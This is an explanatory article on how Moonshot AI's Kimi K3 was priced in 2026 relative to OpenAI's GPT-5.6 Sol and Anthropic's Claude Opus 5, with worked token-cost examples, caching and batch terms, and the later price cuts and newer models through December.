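# Kimi K3's price compared with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5

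## What was reported in August 2026, and how AI models are priced

Kimi K3 is a large language model, an AI system that reads and writes text, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI launched in July 2026. In August the Japanese business newspaper Nikkei reported that, per unit of use, K3 cost about half as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and about 60% as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, both American models. Nikkei also reported that a company could run K3 on its own machines without paying Moonshot for each use, but would have to invest millions to tens of millions of yen in infrastructure.

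The two ratios compare charges that grow with every request a customer sends. The yen figure is for a purchase that a company makes before its machines process any text. Neither the ratios nor the yen figure shows what a finished piece of work costs, which is usually what a buyer wants to know.

### What Nikkei claimed

Nikkei's remarks on cost accompanied a ranking of generative AI models, based on joint tests by NIKKEI Digital Governance, one of its specialist outlets, and the American company Weights & Biases. K3 came sixth overall, ahead of the models from Google and SpaceXAI. It did well on software development (ninth) and reliability (eighth) and poorly on ethics (33rd) and on suppressing inappropriate content (70th). Cost did not count toward the scores, according to *日、美合作AI實力調查 中國Kimi K3排名第6*, a summary by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 of the story in Nikkei's Chinese edition. Nikkei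 mentioned cost separately, as a further advantage of K3.

In that summary, the ratios apply to K3's "charge per unit of use", with no dollar prices given. All three companies bill by the token, a fragment of text roughly three to four characters long in English, so Nikkei probably compared prices per million tokens. It is unclear which prices it used, because companies charge different rates for different kinds of tokens. In July, The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 while signaling* listed K3 at $3 per million tokens of text sent to the model and Sol at $5. K3's price for those tokens is 60% of Sol's, so "about half" must be based on another price or a mix of prices.

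Nikkei also concluded that K3 offered clearly better value for its performance. This claim goes further than the ratios because it holds only if K3 uses a similar number of tokens for the same work.

Nikkei explained its figure of a few million to several tens of millions of yen by saying that K3 is too large to run on an ordinary personal computer. The summary doesn't tie that range to a particular machine. ASCII.jp's *Fable級が無料”は本当か AI市場を震撼させた「Kimi K3」を試した結果* put a suitable server at more than 100 million yen, above Nikkei's range.

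### The three models

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July, according to 田邉 (2026), *AI モデルのコモディティ化は進むのか*, written for the Daiwa Institute of Research in Tokyo. Some outlets date the launch to 17 July. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training and uses to generate its output. K3 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download the weights and, within the terms of the licence, run or adapt them. Open-weight models differ from open-source ones in that the developer keeps the training data, according to The Irish Times' *Amid a wall of blue tote bags, China’s vaulting AI ambitions come* (2026), although people often call them open source.

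K3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Much of its network consists of 896 parallel blocks called experts, and the model uses only 16 of them for any given token. The active parameters, those used for one token, total 104 billion, or just under 4% of the full set. The amount of computing per token depends on the active parameters, so K3 is much cheaper to run per token than its size suggests. It still needs a very large machine, because the next token may use different experts and the full set of parameters takes up about 1.56 terabytes of memory.

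GPT-5.6 Sol is a little older. OpenAI opened a limited preview on 26 June 2026 and described Sol in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) as the flagship of a series that also includes the cheaper Terra and Luna. General release followed on 9 July, as *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, had announced. Tarre (2026) reported the launch the next day in *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 models with new coding push*.

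Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, three days before K3's weights came out. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* presented the model as nearly as capable as Claude Fable 5 at half the price. Nikkei's ratio would have been about 30% instead of about 60% if it had compared K3's price with Fable 5's.

Sol and Opus 5 are closed models. Their parameters aren't public, and OpenAI and Anthropic control access and price. Nobody can download either model and look for a cheaper way to run it, so neither has an equivalent to two of K3's costs, the price other companies set for it and the cost of running it on one's own hardware.

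### How the bill is calculated

Businesses mostly use these models through an API, which lets their software send requests to a hosted model, and they pay according to use. (Moonshot also sells monthly memberships, but those cover a bundle of features and credits and have no fixed price per token.) The developer charges different rates for the text sent to the model (input) and the text it produces (output). The published rates are called the list price, usually written as input/output in dollars per million tokens. K3's list price is $3/$15.

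Input tokens are everything the customer's software sends, including the user's question, any standing instructions, attached documents and the earlier part of the conversation. Output tokens are everything the model generates. They cost more because generating text takes more computation than reading it, as Moonshot's pricing guide explains (Kimi, 2026). K3's output tokens cost five times as much as its input tokens.

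A large part of the output may not appear in the answer. Before answering, models such as K3 write out intermediate steps in which they try an approach, check it and sometimes start again. Moonshot bills the tokens in these steps, called reasoning tokens, as ordinary output.

Suppose a company sends K3 a contract of about thirty pages and a question about one clause, 20,000 tokens in all. The model generates 3,200 tokens of reasoning and then an 800-token answer, or around 500 to 600 words. The token counts are invented for this example, but the rates are Moonshot's.

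| Part of the request | Tokens | Rate per million | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract and question (input) | 20,000 | $3.00 | $0.060 |
| Reasoning (output) | 3,200 | $15.00 | $0.048 |
| Answer (output) | 800 | $15.00 | $0.012 |
| Total | 24,000 | | $0.120 |

The request costs 12 cents before tax. Half of that is for reading the contract, and a tenth is for the answer, which is the only part the customer sees.

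Suppose the company then asks a second question about the same contract. The model does not retain the first exchange, so the software sends the contract again, along with the first answer and the new question. If the model has recently processed the same text, its servers can reuse stored results, so developers charge less for the repeated part, known as cached input. Moonshot bills cached input at $0.30 per million tokens, a tenth of the normal input rate. The 20,000 repeated tokens then cost $0.006, and another 1,000 tokens of new input add $0.003. If the reasoning and answer are as long as before, the output adds $0.060. The second question therefore costs 6.9 cents, compared with 12.3 cents without the discount.

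This modest saving grows quickly when a model works as an agent, taking many steps in a row and using software tools, because the earlier text goes back to the model at each step. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, found that K3 took 83 turns on average to finish a task in AA-Briefcase, its test of long office assignments. Over 83 turns, a 20,000-token document sent in the first turn is resent 82 times, which costs about 49 cents at the cached rate and $4.92 at the full rate.

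OpenAI and Anthropic also take 90% off cached input, but they charge extra to store the text. OpenAI's announcement, quoted on Willison's blog (2026), set the price of such a "cache write" at 1.25 times the normal input rate. Anthropic charges the same multiple to store text for five minutes and twice the normal rate to store it for an hour, according to the price table in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 delivers near-Fable 5 performance at half the token*. Moonshot caches automatically and lists no separate charge for it. Comparing only the headline input and output prices slightly disadvantages K3 because it omits this difference.

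Customers have some control over how much a model reasons, and so over their bill, through a setting called reasoning effort. It changes the number of tokens used but not the price per token. Opus 5 has five levels, from low to max. Sol has six, the lowest of which is "none", according to OpenAI's documentation page, *GPT-5.6 Sol*. Sol customers can therefore avoid paying for reasoning on simple questions, whereas K3 always reasons, though it also has an effort setting.

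### Four meanings of "cost"

The simplest meaning of "price" is the list price, which is what the developer charges per million tokens. List prices can be compared exactly by dividing K3's charge for a given number of input, cached input and output tokens by a rival's charge for the same numbers. Nikkei's "about half" and "about 60%" make most sense as ratios of this kind. List prices can change, so each one needs a date. OpenAI launched Sol at $5/$30, and its documentation later showed $4/$20.

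Cost per task is the total charge for all the tokens a model uses to complete one piece of work. If one model costs half as much per token as another but uses twice as many tokens, the customer saves nothing. The Decoder noted that Claude Opus 4.7 cost 30 to 40% more per task than Opus 4.6, although Anthropic charged the same rates for both. K3 uses many tokens on long assignments. In AA-Briefcase it generated about 120,000 output tokens per task, compared with 42,000 for its predecessor, Kimi K2.6. At $15 per million tokens, that output costs about $1.80 per task, not including input.

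Customers can also buy access to K3 from third-party hosts, companies that run open-weight models on their own machines. These hosts set their own prices, so Moonshot's list price does not show what they charge. No such host was available when K3 launched. OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, listed K3 from the start, but every request went to Moonshot. Other companies could offer K3 once its weights were released. By then there was unmet demand, because Moonshot had run short of computing capacity and stopped taking new subscriptions within days of the launch. ASCII.jp's reviewer, still on Moonshot's waiting list on 2 August, tried K3 through a pay-as-you-go service from LM Studio instead, starting with $10 of credit.

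A company that self-hosts a model runs it on hardware it owns or rents, so there is no price per token. The company pays for accelerators (the specialised chips that run AI models), servers, power and staff, and the total is much the same whether the machines are busy or idle. Its cost per token is that total divided by the number of tokens the machines process, so the same server costs far more per token for a company that sends it a few hundred questions a day than for one that keeps it working day and night. Nikkei's yen figure covers only the initial investment. Comparing it with $3/$15 would also require at least the hardware's lifespan, its running costs and the amount of work it does.

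## List prices: where "half" and "60%" come from

Both of Nikkei's ratios match the list prices of early August 2026, though "about half" is accurate only for output tokens. K3's output tokens cost half as much as Sol's and its input tokens cost 60% as much, so the saving against Sol depended on the ratio of input to output tokens. All of K3's rates were 60% of those for Opus 5.

### The prices in early August

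| Dollars per million tokens | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | $3.00 | $0.30 | $15.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $0.50 | $30.00 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $5.00 | $0.50 | $25.00 |
| K3 as a share of Sol | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| K3 as a share of Opus 5 | 60% | 60% | 60% |

K3's rates come from the price table that Moonshot put on its Kimi documentation site at launch. R&D World, a trade publication, published the Sol rates the day after K3's launch, and *GPT-5.6 API pricing changes*, a later post on OpenAI's developer forum, lists the same rates as the "old" prices. For Opus 5, The Decoder listed $0.50 for cached input at the July launch, and Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), a rate card effective from 31 August, has the same figure.

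Sol's old prices are the right ones for checking Nikkei's claim, because after OpenAI cut Sol's prices on 21 August, K3 cost well over half as much as Sol. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) reported the cut the same day.

The prices in the table show that Nikkei must have counted output prices, because K3's input price is 60% of both rivals'. K3's output price is exactly 50% of Sol's and 60% of Opus 5's. Adding each model's headline input and output prices gives $18 for K3, $35 for Sol and $30 for Opus 5, which makes K3's total 51% of Sol's and 60% of Opus 5's. Nikkei could have used either method, since both round to half and 60%.

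### How the ratio changes with the mix of tokens

Nearly every request uses both input and output, so a real customer's ratio against Sol lay somewhere between 60% and 50%. To find it, let *s* be the share of all tokens that are output, and leave caching aside for the moment. A million tokens then cost 3(1 − *s*) + 15*s* dollars on K3 and 5(1 − *s*) + 30*s* dollars on Sol. K3's price ratio, meaning its price divided by Sol's for the same tokens, is:

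(3(1 − *s*) + 15*s*) ÷ (5(1 − *s*) + 30*s*)

For Opus 5, the 30 becomes 25. Both numbers in the denominator are then K3's numbers divided by 0.6, so the ratio is 60% for any value of *s*.

| Output share of tokens | K3, per million tokens | Sol | Opus 5 | K3 ÷ Sol | K3 ÷ Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $3.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 | 60% | 60% |
| 10% | $4.20 | $7.50 | $7.00 | 56% | 60% |
| 50% | $9.00 | $17.50 | $15.00 | 51% | 60% |
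| 100% | $15.00 | $30.00 | $25.00 | 50% | 60% |

The last two columns differ because the companies priced output differently relative to input. Moonshot and Anthropic both charged five times as much for output as for input, so K3's percentage discount against Opus 5 was the same for both. OpenAI charged six times as much, so K3's discount against Sol grew as output made up a larger share of the tokens.

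Most of that change happens at small values of *s*, because output costs so much more than input that even a little of it makes up a large part of the bill. K3's price falls to 55% of Sol's when a seventh of the tokens are output, and to 51% when 60% of them are output.

The contract question from the previous section, with 20,000 tokens of input and 4,000 of output, cost 12 cents on K3. At the same token counts, it would have cost 22 cents on Sol and 20 cents on Opus 5, so K3's price was 55% of Sol's and 60% of Opus 5's. The ratio is closer to Nikkei's figure when most of the tokens are output. A 500-token maths problem with 10,000 tokens of reasoning and answer costs 15.2 cents on K3 and 30.3 cents on Sol, almost exactly half. The ratio is higher when most of the tokens are input. A 100,000-token report with a 1,000-token reply costs 31.5 cents on K3 and 53 cents on Sol, or 59%.

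K3's rate was 60% of Sol's for both cached and uncached input, so only output can bring K3's bill below 60% of Sol's. The ratio between the two bills is 60% minus one percentage point for every tenth of the Sol bill that comes from output. In the contract example, output makes up 12 of Sol's 22 cents, or just over five tenths, so the ratio is just under 55%. Caching makes input cheaper, which raises output's share of the bill and moves the ratio towards half.

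### A recorded coding session

Hypothetical token counts can produce any ratio in this range, so a real bill is useful. *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code* (Dubach, 2026) includes one from July. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming tool, in which an AI agent reads and edits files and runs commands. Dubach kept the tool and its settings but sent the requests to K3 through OpenRouter.

The log covered 115 requests with 13.64 million input tokens, of which 12.95 million were cached, and 82,307 output tokens. The average request had about 119,000 input tokens and 700 output tokens. This is normal for an agent, which often reads a long record of its earlier steps and writes only a short command in reply.

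OpenRouter charged $7.18. Multiplying the token counts by Moonshot's list prices gives $7.19, and the extra cent comes from rounding in the published counts. The same counts at the early-August rates for the other two models give the following totals, calculated before rounding:

| Part of the session | Tokens | K3 | Sol | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 0.69 million | $2.07 | $3.45 | $3.45 |
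| Cached input | 12.95 million | $3.89 | $6.48 | $6.48 |
| Output | 82,307 | $1.23 | $2.47 | $2.06 |
| Total | 13.72 million | $7.19 | $12.39 | $11.98 |

K3's total is 58% of Sol's and 60% of Opus 5's. The Sol ratio is slightly lower because output, though 0.6% of the tokens, accounts for a fifth of the Sol bill. For agent work like this, "about 60%" is a more accurate description of K3's price relative to either model than "about half".

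Cached input was the largest item on the K3 bill even at a tenth of the normal rate. Without that discount, the session would have cost about $42.

Dubach did a similar calculation for Opus 4.8, which had the same rates as its successor, Opus 5, and got $11.96. He noted that he had not run the work on Anthropic's models, which might have used a different number of tokens or reused less of the text. The same caveat applies to the Sol and Opus 5 columns here, which assume equal token use.

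### When the standard rates don't apply

Developers charge more than the standard rate for some kinds of service and less for others, and their terms differ enough to substantially raise or lower K3's price ratio. In the table below, the terms for Sol and Opus 5 come from documentation dated late August or later. The dollar amounts for Sol are its early-August prices scaled by OpenAI's multiples.

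| Type of charge | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts above 272,000 tokens | Standard rate | 2× input, 1.5× output | Standard rate |
| Storing text in the cache, per million tokens | No separate charge in August; later $3.00 for 5 minutes or $6.00 for an hour | $6.25 for at least 30 minutes | $6.25 for 5 minutes or $10.00 for an hour |
| Batch jobs | No discount listed at launch; later 60% of the standard rate | 50% of the standard rate | 50% of the standard rate |
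| Fast mode | None listed at launch | 2× the standard rate | 2× the standard rate |

### Long prompts

All three models accept about a million tokens in one request, but OpenAI doubles the input rate and raises the output rate by 50% once a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens. The higher rates apply to the whole request, including the first 272,000 tokens. At the early-August prices, that made Sol's rates $10 for input and $45 for output. OpenAI's main price list, *Flagship models*, also shows the cached-input rate doubling.

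Moonshot has no such threshold. Kimi's help page *API pricing* describes K3's price as flat regardless of length. Anthropic also charges one rate, and its *Pricing* page gives the example of a 900,000-token request that costs the same per token as a 9,000-token one.

A request with exactly 272,000 input tokens (around 400 pages) and 5,000 output tokens costs $1.51 on Sol and $0.89 on K3, or 59% as much. Adding one more page nearly doubles the cost on Sol, to about $2.95, but hardly changes the cost on K3. K3 then costs 30% as much as Sol and still 60% as much as Opus 5.

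Agents can cross the threshold even if nobody sends a long document, because the record of their work grows with each step. The average request in Dubach's session was well below 272,000 tokens, but later requests in a long session tend to be larger. If any of Dubach's requests exceeded the limit, the $12.39 for Sol is too low. Software can avoid the surcharge by summarising earlier steps before the prompt gets that long, though this loses some detail.

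### Writing to the cache

In August, OpenAI and Anthropic charged extra for storing text in the cache and Moonshot did not, but Moonshot has since changed its terms. A copy of the Kimi caching guide from 24 August describes caching as fully automatic, with no extra charge. By 25 October, TrustList's *Moonshot to retire its Kimi K2 API models* was reporting that K3 billed cache writes separately, so the change came between those dates.

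The change made little difference to most customers. The current Kimi guide lists $3.00 per million tokens for the default five minutes of storage, and Moonshot says existing requests cost the same overall because the input price had always included storage. The rates are consistent with this, since ordinary K3 input also costs $3.00. Only customers who choose an hour of storage pay more than before, at $6.00. According to Moonshot, the extra $3.00 pays for itself once the customer has reused the text twice.

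For stored text, K3's rate was 48% of the $6.25 that Sol and Opus 5 charged. The effect on a whole bill is smaller. If every new input token in Dubach's session had gone into the cache at $6.25, K3's total of $7.19 would have been 54% of Sol's $13.26 and 56% of Opus 5's $12.85. With an hour of storage, the Opus 5 total would have been $15.43 and K3's share 47%. Moonshot has since introduced its own rate for an hour of storage, $6.00 against Opus 5's $10.00, which brings K3 back to 60%.

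How long cached text lasts can matter more than what it costs to store. OpenAI promised in its launch announcement, which Willison quoted, to keep Sol's cached text for at least 30 minutes. Moonshot's August guide gave no minimum, and K3's default is now five minutes from the last use. Suppose a programmer stops for 15 minutes in the middle of a 100,000-token conversation. At the early-August rates, reading the conversation back from Sol's cache would have cost 5 cents. If K3's cached copy had expired, processing the conversation again would have cost 30 cents, six times as much, even though Sol is supposed to be the more expensive model.

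Over a long session, such misses could cancel the whole discount. In Dubach's session, 95% of the input came from K3's cache. If only 81% had, the session would have cost $12.39, the same as on Sol with 95% cached. Dubach's log shows no sign of this problem, but it covers only one session, and a buyer cannot tell from the published rates alone how often the discount will apply.

### Fast modes and web searches

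OpenAI and Anthropic both charge twice the standard rate for faster responses. OpenAI renamed its version from priority processing to Fast mode on 30 July. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's version runs at 2.5 times the normal speed. Doubling the early-August rates gives $10/$60 for Sol and $10/$50 for Opus 5. K3's standard price was therefore between 25% and 30% of Sol's fast price and 30% of Opus 5's.

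Those figures overstate K3's price advantage, because they compare standard service with a faster one that Moonshot's launch price list did not include. Moonshot priced speed the same way in October, when it released an updated model, K3.1 Pro. Exame's *Kimi K3.1 Pro chega com foco em programação e API mais barata* (2026) reported a "Highspeed" variant that cost twice the standard rate and, according to Moonshot, was two to three times as fast. If every developer doubles its price for speed, the ratio between two models' fast-mode prices is the same as the ratio between their standard prices.

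Web searches are billed separately. Moonshot's help page lists a price of $0.004 per search, which is 40% of the $0.01 ($10 per thousand) that OpenAI and Anthropic both charge. At launch, however, Moonshot advised customers on the Kimi price page not to use the search tool while it updated the tool.

### Batch jobs

K3 was the most expensive of the three only for batch jobs. In a batch job, a customer submits a large set of requests and agrees to wait for the results. The developer charges less because it can process the requests when its machines are less busy. A company might use this to classify a year's worth of customer emails overnight.

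With the 50% batch discount, Sol cost $2.50/$15 at the early-August rates, and Anthropic lists $2.50/$12.50 for Opus 5. K3's launch price table had no batch discount, so its price stayed at $3/$15. For work that could wait, K3's input cost 20% more than either rival's, while its output cost the same as Sol's and 20% more than Opus 5's. The contract question would have cost 12 cents on K3, 11 cents on Sol and 10 cents on Opus 5. Cached input also cost more on K3 than on Opus 5, at $0.30 per million tokens against $0.25, because Anthropic applies the batch discount to cached input too.

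Moonshot later added a batch discount too. Kimi's *Model Pricing* sets K3's batch rate at 60% of the standard one, or $1.80/$9. At that rate, the contract question costs 7.2 cents, which is 65% of Sol's early-August batch price and 72% of Opus 5's. K3's price advantage is still smaller in batches than in ordinary use, because Moonshot takes 40% off while its rivals take off half.

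## Why the prices were set there, and how long the gap lasted

Moonshot priced K3 well below Sol and Opus 5, but at more than three times the price of its previous model. The gap with Sol closed within ten weeks. OpenAI cut Sol's price on 21 August, and on 22 September it released a newer Sol that cost less than K3.

### From K2.6 to K3

| Dollars per million tokens | Kimi K2.6 | Kimi K3 | K3 ÷ K2.6 |
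|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $0.95 | $3.00 | 3.2 |
| Cached input | $0.16 | $0.30 | 1.9 |
| Output | $4.00 | $15.00 | 3.8 |

The K2.6 rates come from The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*. At those rates, the contract question that costs 12 cents on K3 would have cost 3.5 cents, and Dubach's coding session would have cost $3.06 instead of $7.19. The session's increase is proportionally smaller because most of its tokens were cached input, whose rate rose least. Both estimates assume that K2.6 would have used the same number of tokens as K3.

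Moonshot raised its prices in one step, with K3. In June, a month before K3, it launched a coding model, K2.7 Code, at the same $0.95/$4 as K2.6, according to *Kimi K3 pricing vs the frontier* (2026), a price guide from Solvimon, which sells billing software. Sol launched at $5/$30, so K2.6 cost 19% as much for input and 13% as much for output. If Nikkei had compared K2.6 with Sol, it would have reported "less than a fifth" instead of "about half".

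Commentators apparently saw the new price as high or low depending on which models they compared it with. The Decoder, comparing K3 with K2.6, took the price as a sign that Chinese developers had stopped selling their best models at very low prices. Caixin's *Kimi K3 Demand Surge Forces Moonshot AI to Pause Sign-Ups* (2026), presumably comparing K3 with American models, called the pricing "aggressive" and said that it had helped set off a selloff in Chinese AI shares.

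### Size, scarce computing power and rivals' prices

K3 is larger than K2.6, and larger models generally cost more to run. Caixin described K3 as the largest open-weight model to date, ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro. But size doesn't determine price. In November, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.66/$1.98 off-peak and twice that at peak times, according to Solvimon's list, so even its peak price was less than half of K3's.

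Moonshot's next model is better evidence. On 23 October the company began selling K3.1 Pro for a third less than K3. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, described it as a further-trained version of K3 with 3 trillion parameters. K3.1 Pro was no smaller than the model Moonshot had been selling three months earlier, so the company had either found cheaper ways to run it or accepted a smaller margin.

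Moonshot was also short of computing power. On 19 July, three days after the launch, it stopped taking new consumer subscriptions. The company said that requests in the first 48 hours had far exceeded its projections and brought its computing cluster close to its limit (TechNode, 2026). It reserved its capacity for existing subscribers and planned to reopen subscriptions gradually as it added capacity, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (Jul. 20)* (2026).

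Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, told the World Economic Forum earlier in the year that the company could not simply add computing power and so had to concentrate on research and efficiency (Fortune, 2026). Fortune attributed this limit to American export controls, which keep the most advanced AI chips from Chinese developers. Moonshot also needed more of Nvidia's advanced chips to train K4, K3's planned successor, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Startup Moonshot Seeks More Nvidia Blackwell Chips for Next Model*.

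These statements are about capacity, not price, so it is an inference that scarcity kept K3's price up. The inference is reasonable, because a company that can't serve all its customers gains little by charging less. But the surge in demand can't have been the reason for the original price, because Moonshot set that price before the surge and said it had not expected so much demand. When the shortage came, the company closed sign-ups and left the API price at $3/$15.

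Moonshot may have based its prices on what its rivals charged. K3's rates for input, cached input and output are the same as the standard rates for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic's mid-priced model. K3.1 Pro's price of $2/$10 also matched that of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, as Willison (2026) noted on the day it came out. Two matches in a row suggest that Moonshot chose these prices deliberately, but round-number prices are common, so both could be coincidences.

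If K3's price was based on Sonnet 5's, customers never saw the two models at the same price. Anthropic was selling Sonnet 5 at an introductory $2/$10, a third less than K3, and planned to raise the price after 31 August. It cancelled the increase on 10 August, according to Solvimon.

### OpenAI's two price cuts

Anthropic released Opus 5 eight days after K3's launch, at the same $5/$25 price as Opus 4.8.

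OpenAI cut the prices of its smaller models first. On 30 July it reduced Terra by 20%, from $2.50/$15 to $2/$12, and Luna by 80%, from $1/$6 to $0.20/$1.20. It left Sol at $5/$30 (OpenAI, *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, 2026). Until then, Terra had been the OpenAI model closest to K3 in price, with the same output rate and slightly cheaper input. After the cut, K3 cost 50% more than Terra for input and 25% more for output.

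On 21 August, OpenAI lowered Sol's price to $4/$20 and its cached-input rate from $0.50 to $0.40. OpenAI presented this as a promotion lasting at least until 21 November. VeitB (2026) put the reduction at "over 20%" in *20% price reduction for GPT 5.6 Sol*, the announcement on OpenAI's developer forum. The exact figure depends on the mix of tokens, since input became 20% cheaper and output 33%. The cost of the contract question fell by 27%, from 22 cents to 16.

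The cut also stopped K3's price relative to Sol from varying with the mix of input and output tokens. OpenAI now charged five times as much for output as for input, as Moonshot and Anthropic did, so K3 cost 75% as much as Sol for any mix. Caching didn't change the ratio, because K3's cached input price of $0.30 was also 75% of Sol's $0.40. The contract question cost 12 cents on K3 and 16 cents on Sol, and Dubach's session cost $7.19 on K3 and $9.59 on Sol.

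These figures are for standard service. For prompts above 272,000 tokens, Sol's new rates were $8/$30, so K3 still cost half as much or less. But in batch jobs Sol cost $2/$10, and K3 was 50% more expensive until Moonshot gave it a batch discount in October.

Customers of Vercel, a cloud company that resells access to AI models, could buy Sol even at standard speed for a third less than Moonshot charged for K3. Vercel was already offering Sol at half price, and it applied the discount to the new rates too. Zheng (2026), in *GPT-5.6 Sol is now 50% off a lower price*, gave the discounted price as $2/$10 until 18 September.

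Nikkei's "about half" was therefore out of date before the end of the month it appeared in. It had fairly described output prices for 36 days, from K3's launch to OpenAI's cut. "About 60%" stayed accurate longer because Anthropic didn't change Opus 5's price. Reuters' *OpenAI Cuts Developer Pricing For Frontier GPT-5.6 Sol Model* (2026) still listed Opus 5 at $5/$25 after the Sol cut.

### Did K3 force the cut?

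The timing of OpenAI's price cuts is consistent with K3's low price having prompted them, but doesn't prove it. OpenAI cut the prices of Terra and Luna two weeks after K3's launch and three days after Moonshot released the weights, and it cut Sol's price 22 days later. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* pointed out that the first cuts came three weeks after GPT-5.6's launch, whereas price cuts often come months after a model is launched.

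But K3 was one of several new competitors that summer. Opus 5 came out six days before the first cuts. 田邉 lists three more Chinese releases between the first cuts and the cut to Sol's price: DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 31 July, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August and a downloadable version of the Alibaba model on 12 August. The timing fits a response to any or all of them.

K3 could put pressure on OpenAI only if customers could leave, and there is good evidence that they could. Fortune reported that the American start-up Cursor had used an earlier Kimi model to help build its coding agent, and that the delivery company DoorDash gave "lower-level work" to K2.6. Dubach's session showed that a programmer could switch to K3 without giving up Anthropic's tool. Developers can also respond quickly to prices. When OpenAI cut Luna's price, Willison moved one of his demonstration sites to it from a Google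 model the same day.

None of this shows how much business OpenAI lost, or expected to lose, to K3. DoorDash was using Kimi for its simpler work, while OpenAI sold Sol for complex work. Moonshot also could not have taken on many of OpenAI's customers in July, because it was turning away new subscribers. That constraint eased when other companies began hosting K3 at the end of the month, which could help explain why OpenAI held Sol's price in July and cut it in August.

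Press reports linked the cuts to Chinese competition. Axios wrote that cheaper Chinese open-weight models had increased the pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices, and that customers cared much more about price than before. Reuters mentioned "growing competition from Anthropic and Chinese AI models" in its report on the Sol cut. The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut* said price pressure had "likely" played a role in July. It named Microsoft, which was promoting its own models as cheaper alternatives, as well as the Chinese developers. These are journalists' interpretations, not accounts from inside OpenAI, and they concern Chinese models in general rather than K3.

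OpenAI gave a different reason. It said in its July announcement that Sol, in a process led by people, had rewritten some of the software that runs the models, which helped make the model 20% cheaper to serve. It also said that experiments Sol designed and ran had made token generation over 15% more efficient. VeitB also mentioned "improving efficiency" in the August post.

The cuts to Terra and Sol closely match this explanation. If serving a model costs 20% less, OpenAI can keep the same percentage margin while charging 20% less, which is how much it cut Terra's price and Sol's input price. More efficient generation would reduce the cost of output further. If the two gains are separate and the second is exactly 15%, output would cost OpenAI about 30% less (0.80 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 0.70), close to the 33% cut in Sol's output price. The match could be accidental, since OpenAI's costs aren't public and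 the two gains may overlap. The same gains would account for well under half of the 80% cut to Luna. eWeek's *OpenAI Responds to AI Cost Pressure With Deep GPT-5.6 Price Cuts* noted that Luna's new price put it in direct competition with cheap models from Google and Chinese start-ups.

Efficiency does less to explain when OpenAI cut Sol's price and for how long. The company had announced its savings by 30 July but kept charging $5/$30 for another three weeks. It then promised the lower price for only three months, although the savings presumably had no end date. A temporary offer looks more like a move against competitors, or a way to keep an ageing model attractive until its replacement arrived. Users on OpenAI's forum were speculating in August about a new model by November, and GPT-6 Sol came out only a month later.

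If OpenAI was responding to a competitor, that competitor is at least as likely to have been Anthropic as Moonshot. If K3 had been the main concern in July, the obvious price to cut would have been Sol's, because Sol was the closest to K3 in ability. Artificial Analysis gave Sol 59 points and K3 57 on its Intelligence Index, a combined score from several tests. OpenAI instead made its deepest price cut to Luna, its smallest model. When it did lower Sol's price, the new rates were 20% below those of Opus 5, whose output had previously been cheaper than Sol's, but still a third above K3's. Those rates fit an attempt to undercut Anthropic better than an attempt to match Moonshot.

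Lower costs allowed OpenAI to cut Sol's price, and competition probably gave it a reason to pass the savings on. K3 was part of that competition, but there isn't enough evidence to say it forced the cut.

### Prices in December 2026

All three developers have since released newer models. The table compares the newest Kimi with the newest Sol and Opus at each change, using standard input and output prices.

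| From | Change | Kimi ÷ Sol | Kimi ÷ Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Moonshot launches K3 at $3/$15 | 50–60% | 60% |
| 21 August | OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 Sol to $4/$20 | 75% | 60% |
| 22 September | OpenAI launches GPT-6 Sol at $2/$10, Anthropic launches Opus 5.5 at $4/$20 | 150% | 75% |
| 23 October | Moonshot launches K3.1 Pro at $2/$10 | 100% | 50% |

The largest shift came on 22 September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol about an hour after Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Willison wrote of "a new price war". OpenAI again attributed the lower price to lower serving costs, according to Business Today's *OpenAI expands GPT 6 lineup with Sol and Luna models*. Moonshot had not changed K3's price, but it went from 25% below the price of OpenAI's newest Sol to 50% above it. For the next month, Moonshot had no model newer than K3 that matched GPT-6 Sol's price.

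The current prices, with the cost of Dubach's session at the same token counts, are:

| Dollars per million tokens | Input | Cached input | Output | Dubach's session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | $3.00 | $0.30 | $15.00 | $7.19 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 | $4.79 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | $3.50 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 | $13.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | $7.00 |

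Franzen took the K3.1 Pro rates from Moonshot's API platform. Solvimon found K3 still on sale at its launch price on 25 November. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Opus 5.5*, lists the Opus rates. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* states that GPT-6.2 Sol keeps the token prices of GPT-6.1 Sol. マイナビニュース's *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) lists those prices as $2, $0.10 and $10.

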